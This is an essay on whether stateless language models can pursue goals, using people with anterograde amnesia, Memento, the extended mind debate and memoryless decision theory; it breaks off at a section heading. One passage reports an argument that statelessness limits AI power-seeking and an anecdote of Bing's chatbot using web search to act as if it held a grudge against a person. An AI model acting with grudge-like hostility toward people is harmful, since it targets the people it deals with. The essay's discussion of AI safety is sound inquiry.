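# People with anterograde amnesia as a test of whether AI systems without memory can pursue goals

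## Anterograde amnesia and stateless language models

Anterograde amnesia is a severe loss, after an injury or illness, of the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a limitation that looks similar. A model learns a great deal in training, but in ordinary use it keeps nothing from one session to the next. Writers on AI have compared the two since at least January 2023, mostly to explain what these models do badly.

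Some people argue that a system that keeps nothing between sessions cannot pursue a goal, since most goals take longer than a session to reach. People with anterograde amnesia seem to be a counterexample, because some of them run households and hold jobs by relying on notes, routines and a stable character. Whether they are one depends on what amnesia takes away, what it leaves intact, and what a language model has in place of each.

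### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

People with amnesia caused by brain damage typically know who they are. In a survey of the US population, *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, 82.7% of respondents agreed that people with amnesia typically cannot recall their own name or identity, but all 16 experts who answered the same question disagreed. According to *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations*, intellect, language, the ability to plan and control one's actions, and several kinds of memory seemed intact in the classic cases.

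Psychologists divide memory into kinds because amnesia affects some much more than others. Working memory is what people can hold in mind for seconds or minutes while they attend to it, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's life. Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts, including facts about oneself. Procedural memory covers skills and habits, which people can learn and use without remembering how they learned them. Some of these distinctions are fairly recent. In *Forgotten, but Not Gone*, Michael Lemonick finds the distinction between short-term and long-term memory in William James in 1890 and the one between "knowing how" and "knowing that" in Gilbert Ryle in 1949, but he dates the term "episodic memory" to Endel Tulving's work of 1972.

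Observers can easily confuse episodic and semantic memory. Lemonick's main subject is Lonni Sue Johnson, an artist who became amnesic after encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. When she says that she drew covers for *The New Yorker*, she sounds as if she is reminiscing. But she can't say what the first cover showed, or where she was when she heard that the magazine had accepted it. She knows that she drew the covers but can't remember the episodes themselves.

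*Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia* gives the textbook definition of the condition as impaired retrieval from long-term memory with intact retrieval from short-term or working memory. Allen (2018) gives more detail in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*. Patients do well until they are distracted, but often retain very little after as few as 30 seconds of distraction. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., could repeat back a string of digits if it was not too long and nobody interrupted him. Some patients do fail working-memory tests that ask them to bind an object to its location, but the results are mixed. One explanation is that these tests require people to remember more than working memory can hold, so healthy people pass them with help from long-term memory.

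Anterograde amnesia always impairs episodic memory. General knowledge from before the injury may survive fairly well, but researchers still disagree about whether patients can add to it. Adults with amnesia tend to know little about events that made the news or people who became famous after their injury, while people who have had amnesia since birth or infancy do learn facts, though slowly. Allen also reports that many patients struggle to imagine detailed scenes, including future ones, though some do so as well as healthy controls.

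Skills and habits are best preserved. Patients with damage to the inner (medial) parts of the temporal lobes can still learn new procedures, and some other learning happens without any recollection. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* retells the best-known example. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède shook hands with an amnesic patient while hiding a pin in his palm. The next day she refused his hand but could not recall why. This is one anecdote about one patient, but it illustrates how an experience can change what a person does later without leaving a memory the person can report.

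The damage is usually in the hippocampus, a structure within the medial temporal lobes. Allen lists causes including head injury, brain surgery (such as for severe epilepsy), loss of oxygen or blood supply, infection with the herpes simplex virus, and Korsakoff's syndrome, a consequence of alcoholism. Other brain structures are also involved. *Looking beyond the hippocampus* recounts that Hans Gudden found in 1896 that the mamillary bodies, small structures connected to the hippocampus, had wasted away in probable cases of Korsakoff's syndrome.

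Allen reports that patients with anterograde amnesia typically also have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the injury, and that the severity of one appears to track the severity of the other. Both occur in Korsakoff's syndrome, and both can occur even in transient global amnesia, a rare condition that clears up by itself. Larner (2025), in *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, describes that condition as dense anterograde loss with a variable amount of retrograde loss.

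Damage that blocks new memories can also remove old ones, perhaps partly because the brain continues to stabilize a memory after the event, a process researchers call consolidation. Damage to the hippocampus would interrupt this process for recent memories, so a person would lose memories of the last few years but keep those of childhood. The brain may also need the hippocampus to recall any vivid episode, however old. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch told Lemonick that it is "always involved in recovering and reconstructing the past."

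The gradient is well known, but much of the evidence does not fit it. Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024), in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, reanalyzed published data from patients with a definite date of injury, excluding any period in which anterograde amnesia could explain the memory loss. In tests that probed memory decade by decade, 68% of the data did not fit the gradient. However, the cases that did fit tended to involve damage to the hippocampus and temporal lobes, the same areas damaged in most of the patients relevant here.

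### What happens when a program calls a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and these determine how the model responds to any given text. When someone uses the model, the following happens:

1. A program sends in some text, the context. Software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces a little shorter than the average word.
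2. From the weights and the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. This repeats, token by token, until the model produces a stop signal or the text reaches a length limit.
4. The program gets the new text back. The weights are exactly what they were before.

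If θ stands for the model's weights and *c* for the context, the reply *y* is a random draw from a distribution *p*(*y* | *c*, θ). The distribution depends on nothing else except settings such as how much randomness to allow. Two calls with the same context and settings therefore draw from the same distribution, no matter what the model has processed in between. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Nested Learning* that information in the context never alters the layers that hold long-term knowledge.

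Engineers call a system like this stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone puts back into the input. OpenAI describes each text generation request in its documentation as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's documentation tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so they must send the full conversation history with every request.

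A chat program resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message. Suppose a user types that her name is Ana, and the model returns a greeting. If the program then sends only the question "What is my name?", the model has no information from which to answer. The program therefore joins the first message (*c*₁), the greeting (*y*₁) and the new question (*u*₂) end to end, so the second context is *c*₂ = *c*₁ + *y*₁ + *u*₂. The model can then reply "Ana", and to her it looks as though the model remembered. With her fiftieth message, the program also sends the previous forty-nine and all the replies.

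Anthropic notes in its documentation that earlier turns in a transcript do not have to come from Claude, and that developers can write synthetic ones. The model has no separate record to check them against. Anthropic is also testing a feature in which its servers hold the transcript for a short time, so that a program sends only the new messages. The stored thread expires five minutes after the last request. This feature changes who stores the conversation but does not change the model's weights.

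A session is one run of a model with one context, from a fresh start to its end. To carry information between sessions, developers wrap the model in software called a scaffold, which feeds it text, runs the actions it writes out and stores files. A model can write a plan into a file during one session, and if the scaffold puts that file into the next session's context, the model can continue the work.

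A model's weights correspond to the knowledge and habits a patient had before the injury, which the patient can still use but cannot add to. Its context corresponds to working memory, and its files to the patient's notebook, calendar and sticky notes.

### *Memento*

Much of the imagery in this comparison comes from Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000). Its hero, Leonard Shelby, is a former insurance investigator who has been unable to form new memories since an attack in which, as he remembers it, a man raped and murdered his wife. He is hunting an attacker he knows only as "John G." and keeps track of the hunt with Polaroid photographs, handwritten notes and tattoos.

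The system works well enough for Leonard to find and kill people, but it is easy to corrupt. Natalie, a bartender, provokes Leonard into hitting her and later blames the bruises on a man named Dodd, whom Leonard then sets out to confront. Leonard does the worst damage himself. After Teddy, an undercover policeman, tells him that he found and killed the real attacker a year ago, Leonard burns the photographs that would remind him of the killings, writes himself a note that Teddy cannot be trusted, and orders a tattoo of Teddy's license plate number as if it were John G.'s. Once he has forgotten doing this, he takes the note and the tattoo as evidence and shoots Teddy.

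Specialists like the film, with reservations. At a panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Reminders from Hollywood on memory, amnesia, personality* (2022), the psychologist Daniel Schacter praised its portrayal of how severe the condition is, and the neurologist Kirk Daffner was glad that it avoided the Hollywood amnesia that erases a character's identity and clears up after a second blow to the head. The neuroscientist Neal Cohen told Lemonick that the film captured "extraordinarily well" the feeling of an island cut off from the rest of time. It creates that feeling by showing many of its scenes in reverse order, so the viewer doesn't know what has just happened either.

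The main complaint is that Leonard's old memories are too good. Schacter noted that most such patients have some retrograde loss, and Lemonick finds it dubious that Leonard can recall in detail an attack that took place seconds before his own injury. The Harvard panel also doubted that Leonard could remember and follow directions as he does. Lemonick objects, too, that Leonard knows he has amnesia, which he says "real amnesia victims" do not. That is too sweeping, because Lemonick himself describes a patient, Angie, who was acutely aware of her limitations. According to The Science and Entertainment Lab's *Cinematic Visions of Brain Injury, Amnesia, and the Art of Remembering*, Nolan used the medical literature only as a starting point and meant Leonard to exaggerate how everybody copes with forgetting.

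### Who made the comparison, and what for

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compared Leonard with ChatGPT in a January 2023 blog post, *Memento and Large Language Models*. Barak wrote that the prompt and reply together could not exceed 2,048 tokens at the time. Later models can take far more. Barak asked ChatGPT for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, which took place after the model's training data ended, and got generic verses that named neither the teams nor the score. Barak then had ChatGPT summarize the Wikipedia page on the match and pasted the summary before the same request as a "memento". The new poem mentioned Messi, Di María and a hat-trick by Mbappé.

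In a second test, Barak asked for a proof that there are finitely many prime numbers. ChatGPT gave a bad argument in which it counted only about 50 primes below 1,000 (there are 168). Barak had the model list the questions its answer supposedly settled, looked them up in a search engine, gave it summaries of the results, and repeated the request. ChatGPT then replied that no such proof is possible. Barak presents both failures as symptoms of the "amnesia", but only the first looks like one. The result of the match was not available to the model, but its training data surely included proofs that there are infinitely many primes, which are more than two thousand years old. The notes still helped in both cases, and Barak used the theory of computation to argue that working in this piecemeal way puts no basic limit on what a system can compute.

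Andrej Karpathy (2025), a former director of AI at Tesla, reached a much larger audience with *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a keynote at the AI Startup School in San Francisco that June. He asked listeners to think of a new coworker who, over time, learns how the organization works, goes home, sleeps, consolidates what happened that day and develops expertise. Language models do not do this by themselves, Karpathy said, so their users have to directly program the context window, which is a kind of working memory. To illustrate the condition, he recommended *Memento* and the romantic comedy *50 First Dates*, whose protagonists' "weights are fixed" and whose context gets wiped every morning. A written version that Latent Space reprinted uses *50 First Dates* to show how hard relationships become and *Memento* to show how hard it is to work.

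Karpathy's comparison is neurologically imprecise. The nightly memory loss comes from *50 First Dates*, and Lemonick notes that the neuropsychologist Sallie Baxendale has dismissed the film's version of amnesia as unrelated to any known condition. Real patients, like Leonard in *Memento*, forget things within minutes at any time of day. But Karpathy's practical advice does not depend on the films. He was telling people about to build products to put what the model needs into the context, because it will not be there otherwise.

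In April 2025, Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* had already worked out the office version in more detail. Herd imagines a worker with plenty of knowledge and skill who can learn nothing new. Such a person could do simple office tasks by consulting instructions, but almost every task has subtleties. Even data entry goes better once a worker has noticed which errors recur, and an ordinary employee needs only one hint, such as that two fields tend to get reversed, to do better from then on. The memoryless worker's supervisor can only write longer and longer instructions. Herd has heard that developers who build agents this way find it just as maddening as supervising such a person would be.

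Herd concludes that companies will give their models memory, because workers who cannot learn are not very employable. Herd also draws a more detailed analogy than the others do, comparing context management to working memory, retrieval of stored text from earlier sessions to episodic memory, and further training on new material to semantic memory and skill learning. The example of the worker is a thought experiment and may be too pessimistic, since Angie, the patient Cohen studied, held a job as a project manager.

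Behrouz and colleagues use the analogy to motivate a new architecture, called Hope. They describe patients as confined to a short window of the present and the long past before the disorder began, and language models as similarly confined to their context and what they absorbed in training. In Hope, different parts of the network update at different rates, so that some information from the context can be stored in longer-lasting parts. The researchers report promising results on tests of continual learning. However, they mistakenly write that existing memories remain intact in anterograde amnesia, which is true of Leonard but of very few patients.

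Gopal and Quinn (2025), in *Engaging with Film to Teach Students About Virtuous Outsourcing of Cognitive Tasks*, propose that teachers use excerpts from *Memento* to get students thinking about when to hand a task over to a language model. This reverses the roles, since the student is in Leonard's position and the model is one more external aid, like his Polaroids.

Barak, Karpathy, and Behrouz and colleagues all use the amnesic patient to illustrate a shortfall in ability, either facts the model lacks or expertise it never builds up. They don't address whether a system in that condition can pursue a goal. Herd's essay does discuss goals, but its concern is that an agent with memory could come to believe, for instance, that AI systems count as people, and then apply its existing values in ways nobody intended. On this picture, an agent without memory already has values. *Memento* is more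 directly about a goal than any of the writing that borrows from it. Leonard cannot remember the last ten minutes, yet he pursues one aim for more than a year, and if Teddy is telling the truth, he continues long after achieving it.

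## The argument that goals need memory, and what a counterexample can show

The case against goals in stateless models has four steps:

1. To pursue a goal is to steer towards an outcome over some stretch of time, so the pursuer and its aim have to last that long.
2. Lasting in this way takes memory.
3. A stateless language model has no memory.
4. Therefore a stateless language model pursues no goals.

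Step 3 is too strong, because a model has its context throughout a session. A model that spends three hours looking for a bug can check which fixes it has already tried. The argument can therefore show at most that a stateless model pursues no goal across sessions, though that would still be an important result.

Amnesic patients are relevant to step 2. If some of them pursue goals for weeks or years, then either goals can last in the required way without memory, or these patients have a kind of memory that the argument overlooks.

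### Who makes the argument

Writers defend similar views with different arguments. One appears in a 2023 online discussion beneath the transcript of Eliezer Yudkowsky's interview on the *Bankless* podcast. An anonymous commenter argued, in a dispute with AI safety researcher Abram Demski, that stateless designs would keep powerful systems safe. An assistant could read the log of an earlier session, but that session would not change its weights, and the assistant would keep no running counter of, say, satisfied users. The commenter wrote that power-seeking probably comes from an outer goal such as making more money, which amounts to such a counter. On this view, a system without one gains nothing when the world changes in its favor, and by then a different agent will often have replaced it.

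Demski mostly accepted that engineers would avoid letting state build up, but thought they might allow it anyway because assistants that remember their users are appealing. Demski also pointed out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept no internal state, could search the web, find out who had exposed its code name, Sydney, and respond to that person as if it bore a grudge. The web served partly as a memory that designers cannot erase. The commenter agreed and proposed having separate systems check each other's work.

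The argument is weakest where it assumes that a system must stand to gain. A woman who makes a will wants something to happen after her death, when she will gain nothing from it. The commenter also observed that a new session can continue a long task from the text of the last one, even if a different model runs it. If so, a project can last longer than any agent that works on it, as long as the text is preserved.

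Perrier and Bennett (2025) develop the argument further in *Position*. They hold that something counts as an agent only if an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it from moment to moment within one run, recognize it again in later runs, and describe it without contradiction. They argue that language models don't meet these conditions, and that agents built by adding software around a model don't either, because they remain "ontologically stateless". With a bare model, an observer sees only one prompt and one reply, which is too little to identify an agent. Adding the conversation history helps, but the agent's persistence then depends on whoever selects and trims that history. Files and databases don't change the model itself. "Memory is just another form of context," they write, and the model's next output can still contradict what the file records.

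Perrier and Bennett list statelessness as one of four "pathologies". The others are that models pick words partly at random, that small changes in wording can change their answers a lot, and that they interact with the world only through text. A model with perfect recall would still have those three. Perrier and Bennett also treat agency as a matter of degree and want developers to measure it, so their conclusion is milder than step 4.

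Their paper also contains a difficulty for step 2. They write that human beings meet the conditions through "physical embodiment and cognitive unity". A patient with amnesia has one body, which her colleagues recognize every morning even if she doesn't recognize them. If a body can supply some of the continuity that agency requires, memory is not the only source of that continuity.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner writes that "pure" language models such as GPT-3 lack both autobiographical memories that carry over between chats and consistent goals that they pursue over the long term. Buckner lists these separately, along with stable senses, emotional reactions and the executive functions needed to keep to a plan. Such a model may respond viciously to an insult, but it shows no sign of offense once the insult is no longer in the prompt. Buckner thinks adding memory modules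 could help models pursue goals more steadily. On this view, memory helps, but a model could have it and still have no particular goals.

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion with a different argument. Evolution kept only the organisms that kept themselves alive, so survival shapes everything about an animal. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs that people find useful, much as breeders did with dogs and cattle. Nothing in this process is aimed at keeping an individual system going. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role.

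Memory plays a small part in Drexler's argument. He expects systems to acquire lasting world models and cumulative skills, and describes a fleet of machines that pool their experience through shared updates. Such a fleet keeps its knowledge over time without having a continuing self, and he sees no reason for it to develop drives. He also grants that systems can behave in goal-directed ways, which may result from reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in their training data, designs that maintain a goal, or commercial pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers and governments can address it.

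People with amnesia who pursue goals are consistent with Drexler's account. Their drives evolved like anyone else's, and on his account there is no reason for hippocampal damage to remove them. Whether they refute step 2 matters little to his position, because he could give up the whole argument from memory and keep his own argument.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* cites Drexler and similarly distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self, from the narrow targets of programmed systems. Boudry adds that a language model does nothing if nobody asks it anything. That point is about who starts a session, and a program can start one every ten minutes, much as an alarm clock prompts a patient who would otherwise miss her appointments.

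### Three things that "memory" can mean

In step 2, "memory" could mean new memories in the head, a record kept anywhere, or a lasting disposition. People with amnesia who pursue goals using notebooks refute only the claim that pursuing goals requires new memories in the head.

On that reading, nobody can pursue a goal for longer than working memory lasts unless her brain stores what happens in the meantime. An amnesic who gets her children to school every day and meets her deadlines at work would show that this is false, because she has lost the ability to store new facts and events. Her old knowledge, skills and working memory largely survive, so someone could still claim that pursuing a goal requires some memory in the brain, however old. No patient refutes this weaker claim, but it no longer counts against language models, because their weights store a great deal from before the session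 began.

If "memory" means a record kept anywhere, a patient with amnesia who runs her life from a notebook illustrates the claim that goals need memory. Refuting the claim would require a person who keeps to an aim without notes, alarms or anyone to remind her, or a proof that this is possible.

A lasting disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way whenever the occasion arises. A man who comforts every crying child he meets has one, even if he doesn't remember yesterday's child. It is hard to see how any patient could refute the claim that goals require lasting dispositions, because a patient who kept steering towards the same outcome would show that she had one. But few people would call such a disposition memory, and a stateless model has many of them. Its weights are the same in every session, so the tendencies they produce recur each time, including any goals that came from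 training.

The argument works only if "memory" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3.

| Meaning of "memory" | Does a purposeful amnesic with a notebook lack it? | Does a stateless model lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| New lasting memories in the head | Yes, or very nearly, so step 2 fails | Yes |
| A record anywhere | No | Only if nobody puts its files back into the context |
| A lasting disposition | No | No, so step 3 fails |

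The best remaining version of the argument is that goals require records, so it applies only to models without files. A defender of step 2 could make it more plausible still by claiming only that goals adopted after the injury, or after training, need some kind of record. A woman who wanted to bring up her children before her injury will probably still want to afterward, but if she decides on Monday to repaint the kitchen, she will need a reminder on Tuesday. Similarly, a model may have a general tendency to be helpful in every session, but if a user asks it on Monday to reorganize a database, it will need a record of the request on Tuesday.

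### What one case can prove

Step 2 is the claim that anything that pursues goals across interruptions must have memory, in whichever sense is at issue. A single person who pursues goals across interruptions without that kind of memory would refute it. Most people with severe amnesia may be unable to live alone, but one counterexample would still be enough, just as bats refute the claim that flight requires feathers even though most furry animals can't fly.

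Once step 2 is rejected, a model's lack of memory no longer proves that it has no goals. The model may still have none for some other reason, such as Drexler's. Lack of memory may even remain evidence that it has none. If nearly everything that carries out long projects remembers them, then learning that a system cannot remember should make one less confident that it is carrying one out, and a handful of unusual patients changes that only a little.

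A defender can also narrow the claim and hold that goals require memory unless something else serves the same function. This seems hard to deny, but the defender must then identify what serves that function in patients and check whether a model has anything similar. The dispute is then about bodies, routines, notes and other people rather than memory itself.

What counts as a counterexample depends on whether the claim is that goals need memory logically or only in practice. If a goal without memory is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, then any coherent story about one is a counterexample, including Leonard's in *Memento*. If the claim is about what brains and machines can do in practice, the counterexample has to be a real person, such as Angie, the project manager.

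Clark's *Memento's Revenge* uses Leonard as a counterexample to a claim about knowledge. In the film, a character shouts at Leonard that he doesn't know anything, since in ten minutes he won't even know they have spoken. Clark replies that Leonard's notes and tattoos can count as additions to his long-term knowledge. Clark takes Leonard's quest for granted and asks only what Leonard knows while he is on it. Extending this reply to goals requires a further argument that notes and tattoos can also let Leonard keep to an aim.

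Showing that a model does have goals would take evidence about the model, and it is not obvious what evidence would count. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a decision *D* is goal-directed towards a utility function *U*, which gives every outcome a score, to the extent that we can predict *D* well by assuming that it optimizes *U*. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze is therefore more goal-directed towards getting cheese than one that wanders at random. The definition does not include memory, so a patient or a model could qualify without it.

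Rajcic and Søgaard find that the definition fails in unusual cases. If the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, and aimless wandering looks the same as a search. The observer also has to decide how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its path may fit all three. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. If they are right, people could still dispute whether a model had a goal even if it behaved exactly like a purposeful patient.

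Their paper also distinguishes having a goal from being able to reach it, which matters for amnesia. They describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system is capable of and then measures how fully it uses those capabilities on a task. By that standard, a patient who comes home without the milk may have done as well as anyone with memory as poor as hers could, so it would be wrong to infer that she didn't want milk. Step 2 is probably appealing in part because memory so plainly helps people get what they want, which makes it easy to confuse having a goal with being able to reach it.

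### Whether a notebook is a memory

The best reply to the counterexample is that an amnesic with a notebook is not memoryless, because the notebook is her memory. Philosophers have argued over whether a notebook can count as memory since 1998, when Clark and Chalmers introduced an imaginary man called Otto in *The Extended Mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, where he writes new information and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, decides to go, reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too.

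We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook. They argue that a piece of information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding thought and action, and that it can play that part from outside the skull. They imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street, so he walks there instead. Since only the notebooks differ, the difference in belief must lie in them.

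Not every useful book counts. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure about the last one, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

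An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he looks it up. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, but nobody says this, because she just uses her memory without forming beliefs about it. Otto is so used to his notebook that he treats it the same way. This reply is persuasive about Otto, because Clark and Chalmers can stipulate his habits, but less so about a real patient who has to remind herself to check her diary, or who stares at an entry and wonders what she meant by it.

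Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that thinking could extend beyond the brain but deny that anyone has shown that it does. They argue that ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on what the marks stand for, whereas thoughts in a brain have meaning without any such agreement. They also point out that human memory follows regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and doubt that any comparable laws cover notebooks, photo albums and tattoos. Finally, they argue that a notebook may constantly and causally influence Otto's thinking without being part of it, and that their opponents confuse these two relations.

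Clark answers the point about meaning by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. He thinks we would count those pictures as part of Martian memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, allow that a cognitive state need not consist entirely of representations with a meaning of their own, so a notebook might still be part of one. On the scientific point, Clark concedes that notebook entries, unlike biological memories, don't merge and shift while stored. But he maintains that they guide action in the same way once Otto retrieves them, and that this is all a belief has to do.

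The philosopher Robert Rupert explains the same facts more simply. He holds that outside aids can influence thinking deeply but that thinking takes place in the head, a view Wilson (2013) describes as the hypothesis of embedded cognition. On this view, Otto has a poor memory, and his notebook is a good aid to it but not part of his mind. Rupert also asks where the mind would stop. If a notebook can be part of it, perhaps the phone book and the internet can be too. Clark answers that people don't automatically endorse what they find online, but this makes the boundary of a mind depend on how trusting its owner is.

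Rupert's account seems the simpler one for a patient and her diary. It explains everything she does and why losing the diary feels to her like losing a tool. But the question about goals doesn't depend on which account is right, as long as the same rule applies to patients and models.

### What follows for a model and its files

If Clark and Chalmers are right, the patient with a notebook has a memory and so is not a counterexample to step 2. A model whose scaffold puts the same file of notes into its context at the start of every session meets their first two conditions more fully than Otto, who has to leave his notebook behind when he showers. The third condition, endorsement, is less certain because, as Perrier and Bennett point out, a model's output can depart from its stored record. The fourth is harder to judge. The model wrote the notes, but whether it consciously endorsed anything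 is an open question, and someone else may have edited the file since. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised the same worry about tampering with people's notebooks, which are kept where others can alter them.

If this is close enough to Otto's case, then step 3 is false of a model with files. Strictly, the whole system of model, scaffold and files has the memory and would pursue the goal. Clark and Chalmers similarly view Otto as a combination of a man and a notebook. This partly answers one of Perrier and Bennett's puzzles, whether two agents that run on the same model but read different files are really two. They are, although the answer is less clear where the files overlap.

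If Adams and Aizawa or Rupert are right, the model's files and the patient's notebook are tools, not memory. The model then has no memory from one session to the next, and the patient has no memory of her recent life. But she still gets to work and finishes what she started, so step 2 is false, and the model's lack of memory doesn't show that it can't pursue goals.

The argument holds only if the notebook counts as memory for the patient but the file does not count as memory for the model. Perrier and Bennett discount files because they never truly update the model itself. In severe amnesia, the same is very nearly true of the notebook and the brain. The patient reads an entry, acts on it and forgets it, and has to read it again the next day.

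Adams and Aizawa suspect that only brains contain anything with a meaning of its own, which could be a better reason to treat the patient and the model differently. On that view, the patient interprets her notes with real thoughts, while the model has only conventional marks on the page and perhaps more of the same inside. This might be a good objection to the claim that language models have goals, but it would apply equally to a model that remembered everything, so it doesn't support the claim that goals need memory.

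Otto looks up the museum's location in his notebook, but he already has the wish to go there in mind. His case therefore doesn't test whether the wish itself could be stored in a notebook, which matters more for goals than for beliefs. Clark and Chalmers mention "extended desire" only in passing, when they imagine a waiter who keeps track of a regular customer's favorite dishes. A patient halfway through a month-long project may have to look up the aim itself. She can learn from the entry "finish the accounts by Friday" what she decided, but she won't act on it unless she is already inclined to carry out decisions she finds in her own handwriting. The same applies to models with files. A file can preserve the content of a goal from one session to the next, but the tendency to act on it has to come from the model's weights. A project that began after the injury, or after training, seems to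 need both the record and the tendency to act on it.

A model with no files starts every session from the same weights and whatever the user types. The debate about Otto's notebook doesn't apply to it, because it has no equivalent of the notebook. It can pursue a goal across sessions only if responding to present circumstances in a fixed way is sometimes enough to bring about a distant outcome.

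## What mathematics says about acting without memory

Researchers in planning and machine learning have proved theorems about when a fixed way of responding to the present is enough. They define a policy as a rule that gives an action for whatever the agent observes or remembers. A memoryless policy uses only what the agent observes now.

### When the present shows everything relevant

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, which the agent sees, and the agent chooses an action *a*. The agent receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and the world moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of what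 happens next depend only on the present state and action.

Let *V*(*s*) be the most that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards. Then

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ],

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. The past does not appear in this equation. Two agents that reach the same state by different routes face the same odds and the same rewards from there on, so an action that is best for one is also best for the other. An agent can therefore settle on one best action for each state and use it on every visit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, state this as a known result: every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that simply maps states to actions.

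Suppose a woman who forgets everything within a minute wants a clean plate back in the cupboard. She washes a dirty plate, dries a wet one and puts a dry one away. If putting a plate away earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a dry plate is worth 1, a wet one 0.9 and a dirty one 0.81, no matter who did the earlier steps. If the phone rings while she is drying, she comes back to a wet plate and carries on.

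This proves that an agent can keep working towards an outcome through any number of interruptions without notes, alarms or anyone to remind it. If the wet plate counts as a record of the washing, then every change anyone makes to the world is a record, and the claim that goals need records means only that progress has to be stored somewhere.

### When different situations look the same

A bottle of pills looks much the same whether or not a patient with amnesia has taken today's dose. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, and several states can produce the same observation. An agent that forgets what it has seen and done can then do much worse than one that remembers.

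Singh and colleagues show this with two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of *R* and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −*R* and leaves the agent in place. The rewarded action differs between the two states. The totals below use *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Strategy | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and act correctly | 1 at every step | 10 |
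| Always take the same action | At best 1 once, then −1 forever | −8 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 0 on average | 0 |
| Alternate between the two actions | At worst −1 once, then 1 forever | 8 |

To alternate, the agent must remember one bit of information: which action it took last. Without that bit, it can do no better than act at random. Raising *R* makes the gaps arbitrarily large, so there is no general guarantee that forgetting a little does only a little damage.

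When an agent can observe only part of its situation, the best action generally depends on the whole history of its observations and actions. The agent can compress this history into a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, but storing that belief exactly can take unlimited memory. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) proves a lower bound on how far any agent with only *B* bits of memory must fall short of perfect play. The bound depends on how often the right action depends on something hidden, how much worse a wrong action is, and how much uncertainty remains after the agent combines its *B* bits with what it sees. If the current observation is enough to determine the best action, the agent needs no memory.

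One of their examples has an exact answer. An object moves around a circle of *K* places, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the right place. With probability *q* its sensor reports the place, and otherwise it reports only how far the object has just moved. If the sensor is never wrong and 2^*B* divides *K*, the unavoidable loss is

γ(1 − *q*)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2^*B*/*K*).

With eight places, an agent without memory is right one time in eight when the sensor gives only the movement. One bit of memory raises this to one in four, two bits to one in two, and three bits make it right every time. If the sensor always reports the place (*q* = 1), the loss is zero regardless of memory. A patient's need for a notebook should likewise depend on how much of her day she can work out from her surroundings.

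Good memoryless policies often exist even when the agent can't see everything, but they can be hard to find. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Finding the best policy of any kind, including those that use memory, is PSPACE-complete under partial observation, which is thought to be harder still, according to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025). Even when the right rule exists, the theory doesn't guarantee that a person will form it as a habit or that a model will learn it in training.

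### The absentminded driver

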